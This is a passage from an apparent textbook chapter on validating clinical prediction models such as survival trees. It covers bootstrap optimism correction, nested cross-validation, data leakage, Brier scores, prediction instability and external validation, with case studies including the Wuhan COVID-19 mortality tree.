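Many researchers set aside a random 30% of their patients, build the model on the rest and report how it performs on the 30%. This removes the optimism but leaves fewer patients to build the model on and few deaths to test it against. Collins and colleagues split samples of 200 patients, so each test set of 60 would have included about nine deaths. The test results varied widely from split to split, and on average they fell short of what a model built on plenty of data could reach.

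An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, randomly split 258 patients with meningioma, a brain tumour, into training and test groups 1,000 times. For each split, they built a model to tell high-grade from low-grade tumours on a scan. In one split, the model's area under the curve was 0.882 by cross-validation in the training patients and 0.667 in the test patients. In another, the figures were 0.709 and 0.911. A team that made only one split could have reported either result, and a team that disliked its first result could have split again without reporting the first.

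The loss from holding out patients is not always large. In *External validation*, a simulation with 500 lymphoma patients, holding out 100 of them gave an average area under the curve of 0.70, against 0.71 for cross-validation, and the results varied only slightly more. But that model was a simple regression. With a tree, the smaller training set can also change the cut-offs, so the researchers may test a different tree from the one they would have grown on all the patients.

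### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap lets researchers use every patient to build the model and still estimate its optimism. Suppose a tree grown on 500 patients has an apparent C-index of 0.80. The researchers draw a bootstrap sample of the same size and grow a new tree on it in exactly the same way. They calculate the new tree's C-index on both the bootstrap sample and the original 500 patients. The first value minus the second estimates the optimism, because the new tree has fitted chance patterns in its own sample. Here are three invented rounds.

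| Bootstrap sample | C-index on its own sample | C-index on the original patients | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The average optimism is 0.06, so the corrected C-index is 0.80 − 0.06, or 0.74. The researchers then discard the bootstrap trees and keep the original one, with 0.74 as the estimate of how it will perform. They can correct the calibration slope or the net benefit in the same way. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 bootstrap rounds.

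Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, applied the correction to 2,188 patients with heart attacks. A regression model with eight predictors had an apparent C-index of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. After correction these fell to 0.810 and 0.811, so the nine extra predictors added almost nothing to the C-index.

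The method can underestimate a forest's optimism. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so the second column of C-indexes comes largely from patients used to fit the new model. Suppose a forest scores 1.00 on its development data but would score 0.70 on new patients. If each bootstrap forest scores 1.00 on its own sample and 0.90 on the original patients, the estimated optimism is 0.10 instead of 0.30, and the corrected C-index is 0.90.

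Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, found an error of this kind in a forest that predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They built it on 9.6 million visits and tested it on 3.8 million later ones, where its area under the curve was 0.81. Bootstrap correction had estimated 0.88 and cross-validation 0.83. They also built a forest on half of the original visits and tested it on the other half, which gave an estimate of 0.85. That forest did just as well on the later visits, so with millions of visits, holding out half of them lost little accuracy.

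One remedy is to score each bootstrap model on the patients missing from its sample. This is slightly pessimistic, since each model has learned from fewer distinct patients, so the .632 method mixes the two figures:

0.368 × apparent + 0.632 × left-out

For the invented forest, this gives 0.368 × 1.00 + 0.632 × 0.70, or 0.81, which is still too high. The .632+ method gives more weight to the left-out patients when overfitting is severe. It first calculates R, the share of the model's apparent advantage over guessing that disappears in the left-out patients, and then a new weight w:

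R = (apparent − left-out) / (apparent − 0.5)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

Here R is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, and w is 0.81, so the estimate is 0.19 × 1.00 + 0.81 × 0.70, or 0.76. Iba and colleagues found that the three bootstrap methods agreed well for regression models with at least ten events per predictor, but that all were biased in smaller samples.

*Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model* (Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on simulated survival data. Each patient had four clinical characteristics and activity levels for 15,000 genes, only 200 of which affected survival. The table gives the average area under the curve at three years for a LASSO-type Cox model, with the standard deviation across simulated studies in brackets.

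| Method | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| One 70:30 split | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.58 (0.04) |
| Bootstrap models scored on all the original patients | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| .632+ | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.56 (0.02) |
| Repeated cross-validation | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.03) |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Independent patients | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With 100 patients the model was no better than guessing, but a team that tested its bootstrap models on all the original patients, without subtracting the optimism, would have reported a score of 0.82. Cross-validation came closest to the true performance overall, and the researchers recommend it for data with far more measurements than patients.

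### Repeating every step that used the data

These methods work only if the researchers repeat, in each resample, every step in which the data influenced the model. For a tree, those steps include searching for cut-offs, choosing variables, filling in missing values, choosing the pruning penalty and any merging of leaves. In tenfold cross-validation, the researchers carry out these steps on nine-tenths of the patients and test the resulting tree, unchanged, on the other tenth. Statisticians call it leakage when information from the test patients gets into the model being tested.

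Suppose researchers use data from all 500 patients to choose the best cut-off for a blood enzyme, settle on 365, and record each patient as "high" or "low". They then bootstrap only the regression that uses these labels. Every bootstrap model relies on a cut-off chosen using all 500 patients, including those used to test the model, so the bootstrap cannot measure the optimism that came from the search.

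Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint*, compared this kind of search with a cross-validated version, which assigns each patient to a group using a cut-off found in other patients. The ordinary search overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by at most 5%. When the marker had no effect, cross-validation was unbiased, but the ordinary search still indicated an effect.

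For strong markers, though, the ordinary search with a corrected P-value had about 10% more power than cross-validation to detect the effect. Cross-validation had more power for weak markers, where misleading results are most likely. Both methods lost a good deal of power when risk changed smoothly with the marker.

Choosing variables too early can do more damage than choosing a cut-off too early. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, took 1,284 measurements from the brain scans of 60 patients with glioblastoma. In one analysis they used all 60 patients to choose the measurements before cross-validation, and in the other they chose them afresh inside each training part.

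| Area under the curve | Variables chosen first | Variables chosen inside each part |
|---|---|---|
| Death within one year, scan measurements | 0.816 | 0.593 |
| Death within six months, scan measurements | 0.888 | 0.815 |
| Clinical variables fixed in advance | 0.708 | 0.705 |

The clinical model hardly changed because the researchers had not used the data to choose its variables. The drop for one-year deaths may be unusually large because a processing choice had left many of the scan measurements with almost no information, and searching through such measurements produces more chance associations. Even so, Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection*, found that the same mistake inflated the area under the curve by up to 0.15 across ten other sets of scan data.

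Experienced researchers make this mistake too. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a published model based on gene activity in mothers' blood. The original team had probably chosen its genes using all the women, including those in the test set. The researchers who re-examined the model had made the same mistake in their own study, and learned of it only when a reviewer pointed it out.

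Missing values cause a subtler leak. Imputation usually takes the outcome into account, so if researchers fill the gaps using the training and test patients together, a test patient's death can influence the blood result they fill in for her. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, describes another leak, which occurs when patients have several records. If a woman's first admission is in the training part and her second is in the test part, the model may predict her outcome by matching her to her earlier record. Researchers should therefore divide the data by patient, not by admission.

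Repeating every step takes more programming, but it is feasible. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* repeated its screening and selection of variables in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often it selected each variable. Steps that depend on human judgement, such as a doctor merging two leaves because they look medically similar, are harder to repeat. Researchers can replace them with a written rule, or at least say that the corrected figure does not account for them.

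### Nested cross-validation

A tree has settings, such as its maximum depth, minimum leaf size and pruning penalty. Researchers often try many combinations by cross-validation, keep the best one and report its cross-validated C-index. This figure is too high, even though each tree was tested only on patients who were not used to grow it. Choosing the best of, say, 20 results favours a combination that did well by chance in these patients, just as choosing the lowest of many P-values favours a cut-off that did well by chance.

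Nested cross-validation uses two loops to separate choosing from testing. With 500 patients, the researchers set 100 aside in the outer loop. In the inner loop, they divide the other 400 into ten parts and use them to compare the 20 combinations. They then grow a tree on all 400 with the best combination and test it on the 100. They do this five times, so that each patient is in the test group once, and average the five results. In total they grow 1,005 trees.

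The five winning trees may differ, and none of them is the final tool. Researchers usually build the final tool by running the inner procedure once more on all 500 patients. The nested figure estimates how well a tree built this way will perform.

Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested cross-validation on 32 sets of scan data. Half the patients in each set were used to choose and validate a model, and the other half to check the estimate. Ordinary cross-validation overstated the area under the curve by 0.09 to 0.13. Nested cross-validation was correct to within 0.01 when the final model came from a fresh run of the procedure. On 110 datasets with few measurements per patient, ordinary cross-validation overstated the area under the curve by only 0.008.

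A hospital with ten blood tests and thousands of patients might therefore decide that the second loop isn't worth the computing time. But the outcomes in those 110 datasets were easy to predict, with an average area under the curve of 0.89, and earlier simulations found more bias when the predictors were weak. Prognostic tools often have weak predictors, so the second loop is a sensible precaution for all but very large studies.

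### The integrated Brier score

The C-index measures only ranking, so researchers should also check the predicted risks. They can use the integrated Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) over patients and times. The outcome at a given time, such as one year, is unknown for patients censored earlier, so the usual method leaves them out of that time's average and gives more weight to patients followed for longer.

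The five invented patients from the first section show how the weights work. A, B, D and E have known outcomes at 12 months. C moved away in month 6, when C was one of three patients still under observation, so the chance of not being censored fell to 2/3. Patients whose outcome came after month 6 therefore have a weight of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome at 12 months | Squared difference | Weight | Product |
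|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Dead | 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 |
| B | 30% | Dead | 0.49 | 1 | 0.490 |
| C | 40% | Unknown | – | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20% | Dead | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.960 |
| E | 10% | Alive | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 1.625, and dividing by five patients gives a Brier score of 0.325 at 12 months. Researchers compare this score with that of a model that gives everyone the average risk. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk at 12 months is 70%, and predicting 70% for all five patients would score 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Lower is better, so the model predicts worse than the average risk does, although its C-index was 0.875. Its predicted risks were far too low, and halving them would raise the Brier score to 0.486.

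The weights rely on the same assumption about censored patients as the Kaplan–Meier curve. The score also depends on how common death is. If 5% of patients die, predicting 5% for everyone scores 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the prediction doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Becker and colleagues report such a comparison. Their model for death within six months had an area under the curve of 0.815, but its Brier score was 0.218, worse than the 0.196 from giving everyone the average risk of 27%. Optimism affects the Brier score too. In the simulations by Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues with 100 patients, the bootstrap models scored 0.139 on the original patients, better than the 0.159 of a model that used the true weights. The integrated Brier score therefore needs the same resampling as the C-index.

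### How far one patient's prediction moves

A corrected C-index describes a whole group of patients, so two models with the same C-index can give the same woman very different risks. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) propose checking for this with the bootstrap models that researchers would otherwise discard. They refit the model in at least 200 bootstrap samples, repeating every step, and use each refitted model to predict the risk of every original patient. They then plot each patient's range of predictions against the original model's prediction.

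The test used 752 heart attack patients, of whom 53 (7%) died within 30 days. The sample met the minimum size for a regression with seven predictors.

| Model | Average change in a patient's predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 4.7 percentage points |
| Random forest, trees at most three questions deep | 1.9 |
| The same, with 300 patients set aside to recalibrate it | 4.5 |
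| LASSO regression | 1.9 |

With the default settings, the random forest's predictions for a patient with an original risk of 10% ranged from 0 to 50%. Limiting the depth of the trees made the forest as stable as regression, but choosing the settings automatically made it less stable than either fixed version. Even with the LASSO, predictions for a patient with a risk of 40% ranged from about 20% to 60%.

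For a single tree, researchers can also record how often a patient changes leaf when the tree is refitted. The leaves of different trees do not match one to one, so it is easiest to compare the risks attached to them. Suppose a woman's enzyme reading is 374, just above a cut-off of 365, and the tree gives her a risk of 40%. If the risk threshold is 20% and 220 of 500 refitted trees put her in a leaf with a risk of 10%, the recommendation would change 44% of the time. Riley and Collins call this share the classification instability index. For a man with a reading of 600, the recommendation might change in only ten of the 500 trees. The index is more useful to a doctor than a general warning that trees are unstable. Researchers have since refitted the Wuhan COVID-19 tree 1,000 times in a similar way.

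*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared regression with neural networks and found that decisions flipped mainly for patients near the risk threshold. Predictions varied less when the training set grew from 500 patients to 5,000. Changing only the random numbers used in training also changed the neural networks' predictions. Random forests use random numbers too, so they need enough trees for their predictions to settle.

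Choosing a different method can change a prediction as much as choosing different patients. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models on the same 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six predictors. The models' areas under the curve ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. One person had a 36% risk according to ordinary regression and 3% according to the forest. Both figures are above the 2% threshold for further tests, so the decision would have been the same. Another person had a risk of 2.8% in one regression model and 1.1% in another, so the decision would have depended on the model. Poor calibration explains part of the disagreement, especially for the forest.

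Riley and Collins point out that a model can benefit patients as a group even if its individual predictions are unstable, and that instability matters little at risks far above any threshold a doctor would use. But instability does undermine explanations of single predictions, because SHAP values change when the model changes. A stable model can also be inaccurate. One that gave every heart attack patient a risk of 7% would be almost perfectly stable but useless. And because every bootstrap sample comes from the hospital's own records, a patient can stay in the same leaf in all 500 refits even if that leaf would be wrong for a similar patient at another hospital.

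## Testing the tool at other hospitals

To find out how a tool will perform where patients, laboratories or treatments differ, researchers need to test the finished model, unchanged, on patients whose data were not used to build it. They often skip this step, called external validation. *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier review which found that about 60% of published models for heart disease had never been externally validated, and that most of the others had been validated only once.

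### Running the test

Researchers first fix every part of the model. For a tree, these parts are the questions and their order, the cut-offs and their units, the risk in each leaf and the rule for missing values. If they move a cut-off because it works badly on the new patients, they have made a new tree, which needs testing on another group.

The boundaries between risk groups must stay fixed too. In *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, Royston and Altman (2013) built a score on women with breast cancer in Rotterdam and set a boundary that put 16% of them in the highest-risk group. The same boundary put 8.8% of the women in a German trial in that group. Resetting it to take the top 16% of the German women would have hidden this difference.

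Published papers often leave out the information needed to test a model. Royston and Altman cite a survey in which 9 of 38 research teams did not publish the weights of their models. Testing the predicted risks of a Cox model also requires the baseline survival curve, which papers almost never give. A tree diagram shows the questions, but if it labels its leaves only "high risk" and "low risk", nobody can check its calibration.

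The test patients should be people for whom doctors would use the tool, with predictors measured when doctors would use it. The test group must also include enough deaths to estimate the tool's sensitivity precisely. If a tool correctly predicts all 13 deaths in a test group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 75%. If it correctly predicts 100 out of 100 deaths, the interval starts at 96%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 deaths and 100 survivors.

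In *Assessing performance and clinical usefulness in prediction models with survival outcomes*, McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022) give an example of the results to report. They built a Cox model with three predictors on 2,982 women with breast cancer in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 women from the German trial. The outcome was relapse or death within five years.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
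| C-index on the development data | 0.674 |
| C-index after bootstrap correction | 0.673 |
| C-index in Germany | 0.652 (interval 0.619 to 0.685) |
| Relapses or deaths expected in Germany | 270 |
| Relapses or deaths that occurred | 285 |
| Calibration slope in Germany | 1.05 |

This model transferred well. The bootstrap estimate was almost no fall in the C-index, and the actual fall was small. Researchers should also report the net benefit, sensitivity and specificity at a risk threshold chosen beforehand.

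### Later patients, other places and hospitals left out in turn

Researchers can test a model on later patients from the same hospital to see whether it still predicts well after treatment and the disease have changed. They can also test it in another place, where the laboratories and the patients may differ as well. Van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues (2022) did both in *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time*. They studied two regression models that predict death within 28 days of admission. Researchers developed COPE with data from four Dutch hospitals and NOCOS with data from 12 hospitals in the New York area. Both teams used patients from the first wave of the pandemic, between March and August 2020. The test patients arrived between September and December.

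| Model and test patients | Area under the curve | Average error in predicted risk | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch model, Netherlands | 0.82 | 0.8 points | 0.98 |
| Dutch model, New York | 0.78 | 2.9 points | 0.82 |
| New York model, New York | 0.77 | 5.1 points | 1.33 |
| New York model, Netherlands | 0.81 | 4.0 points | 1.55 |

The New York model had larger errors in New York than the Dutch model had outside the Netherlands. In New York, 21.0% of first-wave patients died, compared with 10.1% in the second wave, so a model fitted to the earlier rate predicted too many deaths. In the Netherlands, the death rate hardly changed, from 10.8% to 10.0%.

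The Dutch team had also adjusted for the date of admission and set its predictions to the death rate at the end of the first wave. A version built only on Dutch patients from March predicted an average risk of 17.1% for the second wave, about seven percentage points too high. The New York team made the same adjustment, but its predictions were still 5.2 points too high on average. A model can therefore become inaccurate within months, even in the hospitals that built it, which is a reason to keep checking a tool after adopting it.

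When a study includes several hospitals, researchers can leave each one out in turn. With 12 hospitals, they build the model on data from 11, test it on the twelfth and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. Statisticians call this internal–external validation. The researchers then build the final model on data from all 12.

The spread of the results matters more than their average. If four hospitals give C-indexes of 0.76, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.60, the average of 0.72 hides that the tool barely works at the fourth. With trees, the cut-offs and even the questions may change from round to round, so the method tests the procedure for growing trees rather than one particular tree. It is also an easier test than one run by a separate team, because hospitals in one project often share a country, a records system and a definition of the outcome.

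### Why cut-offs fail to transfer

Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Laboratories measure it by one of two chemical reactions, and one gives readings about twice as high as the other. A cut-off of 365 in one laboratory could therefore correspond to about 700 in another. Researchers can reduce the problem by dividing each reading by the upper limit of that laboratory's normal range.

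Differences in units cause a simpler error. An American tree for heart failure has a cut-off of 43 mg/dL for urea nitrogen in the blood, which equals about 15.4 mmol/L, the unit that many European hospitals use. A patient with 20 mmol/L is well above the cut-off, but a program that compares 20 with 43 will put him below it.

Doctors' judgements vary too. Pathologists grade tumours from 1 to 3 by their appearance under a microscope. In the data that McLernon and colleagues used, 73% of the Rotterdam women had grade 3 tumours, compared with 23% of the German women. Royston and Altman left grade out of their own model because the two countries had followed different protocols. A tree that split patients by whether their tumour was grade 3 would have sorted the two groups very differently, even if their cancers had been much alike.

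The best cut-off tends to shift with the average value in a group of patients, as the studies of oxygen uptake in heart failure showed. If a hospital admits only the sickest patients, nearly all of them may fall on one side of a cut-off.

Better treatment lowers the risk in a tree's leaves, but the reduction can differ between leaves. Local policy directly affects outcomes that are decisions by doctors, such as admission to intensive care. In the Dutch COVID-19 data, the chance of admission fell with age after 70, because doctors had a policy of not admitting older patients. A tree grown on those records could have wrongly predicted that an 80-year-old was less likely to need intensive care than a 70-year-old. Van Klaveren and colleagues avoided this by testing predictions of intensive care only in Dutch patients under 70.

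Many blood results become more abnormal as death approaches. A cut-off that accurately separates patients who die from those who survive, using blood taken the day before death, may therefore be less accurate on blood taken on arrival.

**The frequency of death.** Suppose a tool predicts whether a patient will die, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Here are its results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, one where 45% die and one where 12% die.

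| | 45% die | 12% die |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 450 | 120 |
| Correct "will die" results | 405 | 108 |
| Patients who survive | 550 | 880 |
| Wrong "will die" results | 55 | 88 |
| Share of "will die" results that are right | 88% | 55% |

The tool classifies 90% of patients correctly in both hospitals, but nearly half of its predictions of death in the second hospital are wrong. A prediction of death multiplies the odds of death by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which here is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds rise from 45:55 to about 7.4:1 in the first hospital, and from 12:88 to about 1.2:1 in the second.

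Researchers can create the same problem by altering their own data. Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022), in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, had complete records for 600 patients, of whom 170 had died. To balance the data, they discarded all but 205 of the survivors, then trained and tested a boosted-tree model on the remaining patients. Among the 73 test patients, 85% of those predicted to die did die. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would have been about 73% in the original 600.

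### The Wuhan COVID-19 tree

Early in the pandemic, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a tree in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. They started with the results of more than 70 blood tests from patients in Wuhan and reduced them to three. These were LDH, C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. The software company Trisotech based its version, *COVID19 Mortality Risk Yan*, on an early draft of the paper, and it gives the leaves as follows.

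| LDH (U/L) | CRP (mg/L) | Lymphocytes | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | Not needed | Not needed | 98% |
| Below 365 | Below 41.2 | Not needed | 0% |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | Above 14.7% | 25% |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7% or less | 85% |

Overloaded hospitals had reason to want such a tool because a doctor could apply it in seconds using routine tests. Yan and colleagues reported that it predicted the outcome about ten days ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

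The tool was based on little data. Yan and colleagues chose the three blood tests using 375 patients, of whom 174 died, which is just over two deaths for each test they considered. They then took the 351 patients who had all three results, of whom 159 (45%) died, grew the tree on a random 70% and checked it on the rest. They also tested it on 110 other patients, of whom 13 (12%) died. Predicting survival for all 110 would have been right 88% of the time, so an accuracy above 90% is a poor measure of how well the tree detects deaths.

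Another team later repeated the random split and regrew the tree 1,000 times from the same three blood tests, checking each version on the same 110 patients. Recall (sensitivity) for deaths ranged from 0.62, when the tree found 8 of the 13 deaths, to 1, when it found all of them. The average was 0.86, so the blood tests do help predict death. But on average only 70% of the patients the trees predicted would die did so, and the lowest figure was 52%. Even with blood taken one day before the outcome, recall ranged from 0.67 to 1. Predictions of survival varied much less, partly because there were 97 survivors to test them on.

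#### What other patients' LDH readings imply

The New York data show that the first leaf's 98% risk of death does not hold everywhere. About 1,940 of the second-wave patients there had an LDH test on arrival, and a quarter of those had a reading of 461 or more, so the tree would have put at least 485 patients in that leaf. Only 216 of all the second-wave patients died, so even if all 216 had been in that leaf, its risk would have been at most about 45%.

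The lower frequency of death explains only a small part of this. By the odds calculation above, a fall in the death rate from 45% to 10% would lower the leaf's risk from 98% to about 87%. Timing may explain much of the rest. The New York readings were taken when patients arrived at hospital, whereas the test in Wuhan used each patient's latest complete blood sample. Treatment had also improved, and the laboratories may have used different methods.

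In *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, Ferreira (2022) reanalysed the Wuhan patients, dividing them at the median LDH reading instead of searching for the cut-off that separated them most sharply. He found that the median depended heavily on which patients and samples he used.

| Wuhan patients and samples | Median LDH | Died, above the median | Died, below the median |
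|---|---|---|---|
| First sample after admission | 328 | 73% | 9% |
| Last sample before discharge or death | 261 | 73% | 0% |
| Patients under 62 | 232.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Patients aged 62 or over | 470 | 99% | 60% |

LDH separates patients in every row, but the same reading carries a different risk of death at different ages. Among older patients with LDH below 470, 60% died, while nearly two-thirds of younger patients above 232.5 survived. The tree does not include age. Other COVID-19 tools use different LDH cut-offs. The CALL score, which Chinese doctors published in 2020 to predict which patients would get worse, uses 250 and 500.

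#### Tests in India, Italy and elsewhere

Bhatia and colleagues applied the Wuhan tree to 120 Indian patients. It correctly predicted whether the patient would die in 88% of cases, which counts in its favour, though the figure is hard to interpret without the number of deaths among the 120. Bhatia and colleagues' own boosted model, which was built on Indian patients and used 33 measurements, was right for 86% of its 73 test patients. The two groups were different, so this does not show that the tree was better. The tree was right about severe illness only 65% of the time, and they took this as a sign that such models may suit only the population they come from. But Yan and colleagues had grown the tree to predict death, so severity was a harder and less fair test.

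The Italian evidence covers the three blood tests, not the tree. Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID-19-associated mortality*, fitted a new regression model to 30 patients in Brescia using age, sex, LDH, CRP and the lymphocyte count. The model's area under the curve was 0.91 in those patients. In a second group of 20 critically ill patients, it was 0.88 for the earliest blood samples and 0.80 for later ones. In a third group, in which only 62 patients had all three results, it was 0.60. The interval ran from 0.45 to 0.75, so the model may have been no better than guessing.

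Masvekar and colleagues also report that the tree itself failed in Dutch patients. Ferreira cites that study and two others, one of them in intensive care, as evidence that the tree performs poorly outside Wuhan. Together, the tests suggest that the three measurements are useful warning signs but that the tree's cut-offs and leaf risks are unreliable elsewhere. A hospital choosing between tools would learn more from a study that ran many of them on the same patients, as one team did with 22 COVID-19 models.

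### A bad model or a narrower mix of patients

A lower C-index at a new hospital does not prove that the model is wrong. Suppose a tree has four leaves with risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and the development hospital has equal numbers of patients in each. If the risks are exactly right, the C-index for death or survival is 0.71. Another hospital sends its mildest cases home and its worst cases elsewhere, so its patients are all in the 20% and 40% leaves, in equal numbers. The death rate is still 30% and both leaf risks are exactly right, but the C-index is 0.62 because the patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

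Statisticians can estimate this effect with the model-based C-index, which is the value the model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. They calculate it from the predicted risks alone. A fall from the development C-index to the model-based one reflects the mix of patients, and any further fall to the observed C-index reflects faults in the model.

Gulati and colleagues tested 104 heart disease models on patients from clinical trials, running 158 tests in all. The median C-index fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trials, and they attribute about half of this loss to a narrower mix of patients. For models of heart attack and related conditions, the C-index fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and nearly all of the loss came from the mix of patients. The model-based C-index, which is the value expected if a model's predictions are correct for the new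 patients, was only 0.71. Trials exclude many patients who are very old or have other illnesses, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

Performance was also better when the trial patients resembled those in the development data. In tests where doctors who had not seen the results judged the two groups to be close, the median C-index was 0.67 and the calibration slope 0.77, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the other tests.

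The mix of patients probably contributed to the poor result in the third Italian group. The first group ranged from moderately ill patients to people who died, whereas everyone in the third was critically ill and the average age was over 70. Age and sex alone gave an area under the curve of 0.80 in the first group and 0.57 in the third. The model-based C-index would have shown how much of the tool's fall from 0.91 to 0.60 was due to the patient mix, but the researchers did not report it.

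#### The testicular cancer tree

In testicular cancer, both explanations apply. Researchers had grown a tree on 332 patients to identify which patients with a poor prognosis had the worst outlook and might gain most from intensive treatment. Van Dijk, Steyerberg and colleagues (2004) tested it on 456 others in *Identifying subgroups among poor prognosis patients with nonseminomatous germ cell cancer*, and the C-index fell from 0.63 to 0.56.

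All these patients had a poor prognosis, so even a good tree would have had trouble ranking them. But a narrower mix of patients does not change the order of the leaves, and the order was different in the new patients. Two-year survival ranged from 33% to 63% across the groups, so the tree still separated some patients, but not as predicted.

Van Dijk and colleagues then grew a new tree on the 456 patients. It differed considerably from the old one, and its C-index after internal validation was only 0.59. If bad cut-offs had been the old tree's only problem, a new search on more patients should have done much better. The researchers concluded that the available patient characteristics could not divide this group much further.

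### The ADHERE heart-failure tree

Some trees still predict well when tested on new admissions. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Acutely Decompensated Heart Failure* (Fonarow, Adams and colleagues, 2005) describes a tree for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The researchers grew it on 33,046 admissions from ADHERE, a registry of 263 American hospitals, using 39 candidate predictors, and tested it on the next 32,229. The tree has three questions, about urea nitrogen (which rises when the kidneys are failing), systolic blood pressure and creatinine, another sign of kidney trouble.

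| Urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | Blood pressure (mm Hg) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Died, development data | Died, later admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 43 | 115 or more | Not needed | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Below 43 | Below 115 | Not needed | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 43 or more | 115 or more | Not needed | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| 43 or more | Below 115 | Below 2.75 | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| 43 or more | Below 115 | 2.75 or more | 21.9% | 19.8% |

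The risk in each leaf changed little in the later patients. The two middle groups swapped order, but their risks had been close from the start, and a doctor could merge them without losing useful information. The C-index was 0.69 in the development data and 0.67 in the later patients. The size of the study probably explains much of this stability. The development data included about 1,400 deaths, or about 36 per candidate predictor, and the finished tree has only five leaves.

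This test used patients who entered the same registry only months later, and their death rate was 4.0%, compared with 4.2% in the earlier group. It was much easier than applying a tree built in Wuhan to patients in New York. Lagu, Pekow and colleagues (2016) ran a harder test, applying four clinical models for heart failure, including one from the ADHERE registry, to 13,163 American patients admitted between 2010 and 2012. The C-indexes were between 0.68 and 0.70. Models that rely on a few routine measurements seem to keep a modest ability to rank these patients by risk over several years.

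### Recalibrating, choosing new cut-offs or giving up

If a tool ranks new patients well but predicts the wrong risks, the hospital can recalibrate it. The usual method adjusts the logarithm of the odds of death:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The number a raises or lowers all the risks together, and b moves them closer together or further apart. If b is 0.64, the median calibration slope in the tests by Gulati and colleagues, a patient whose predicted odds of death are nine times another's actually has about four times the other's odds.

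A hospital can recalibrate a tree without changing its questions or cut-offs. Suppose a tree with three leaves predicts 150 deaths among a hospital's 1,000 patients, but only 92 die. The hospital can correct the predicted total by keeping the calibration slope, b, at 1 and halving the predicted odds of death in every leaf.

| Leaf | Patients | Original risk | Risk with the odds halved | Expected deaths after the change |
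|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 2.6% | 15 |
| Middle | 300 | 20% | 11.1% | 33 |
| High | 100 | 60% | 42.9% | 43 |

The C-index stays the same, but decisions may change. A doctor who acts at a risk threshold of 15% would no longer act on the middle group. If every leaf has many local deaths, the hospital could replace each leaf's risk with the death rate it has observed in that leaf. If there are few deaths, a single correction for all the leaves is safer, because the hospital has to estimate only one number.

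How much recalibration helps depends on how wrong the predicted risks were. Van Klaveren and colleagues found that it improved net benefit substantially in New York but only slightly in the Netherlands. Before recalibration, using the Dutch model in New York was worse than treating nobody at risk thresholds above 35%, although the model was useful at thresholds up to 30%.

Gulati and colleagues measured how much each degree of updating helped. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was below that of the better default, treating everyone or treating nobody, at any threshold between half and twice the average risk.

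| Change to the model | Harmful at some threshold, out of 132 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Overall level of risk corrected | 73% |
| Level and spread corrected | 53% |
| All weights estimated again | 48% |

This definition is strict, because a model counts as harmful even if it fails only at a threshold that no doctor would use. At a threshold equal to the average risk, only 8% of the unchanged models were harmful, and none were after the researchers corrected the overall level. However, they updated and tested each model on the same patients, so the improvements are probably somewhat overstated. The first two corrections produced the greatest gain and need far less data than refitting the model.

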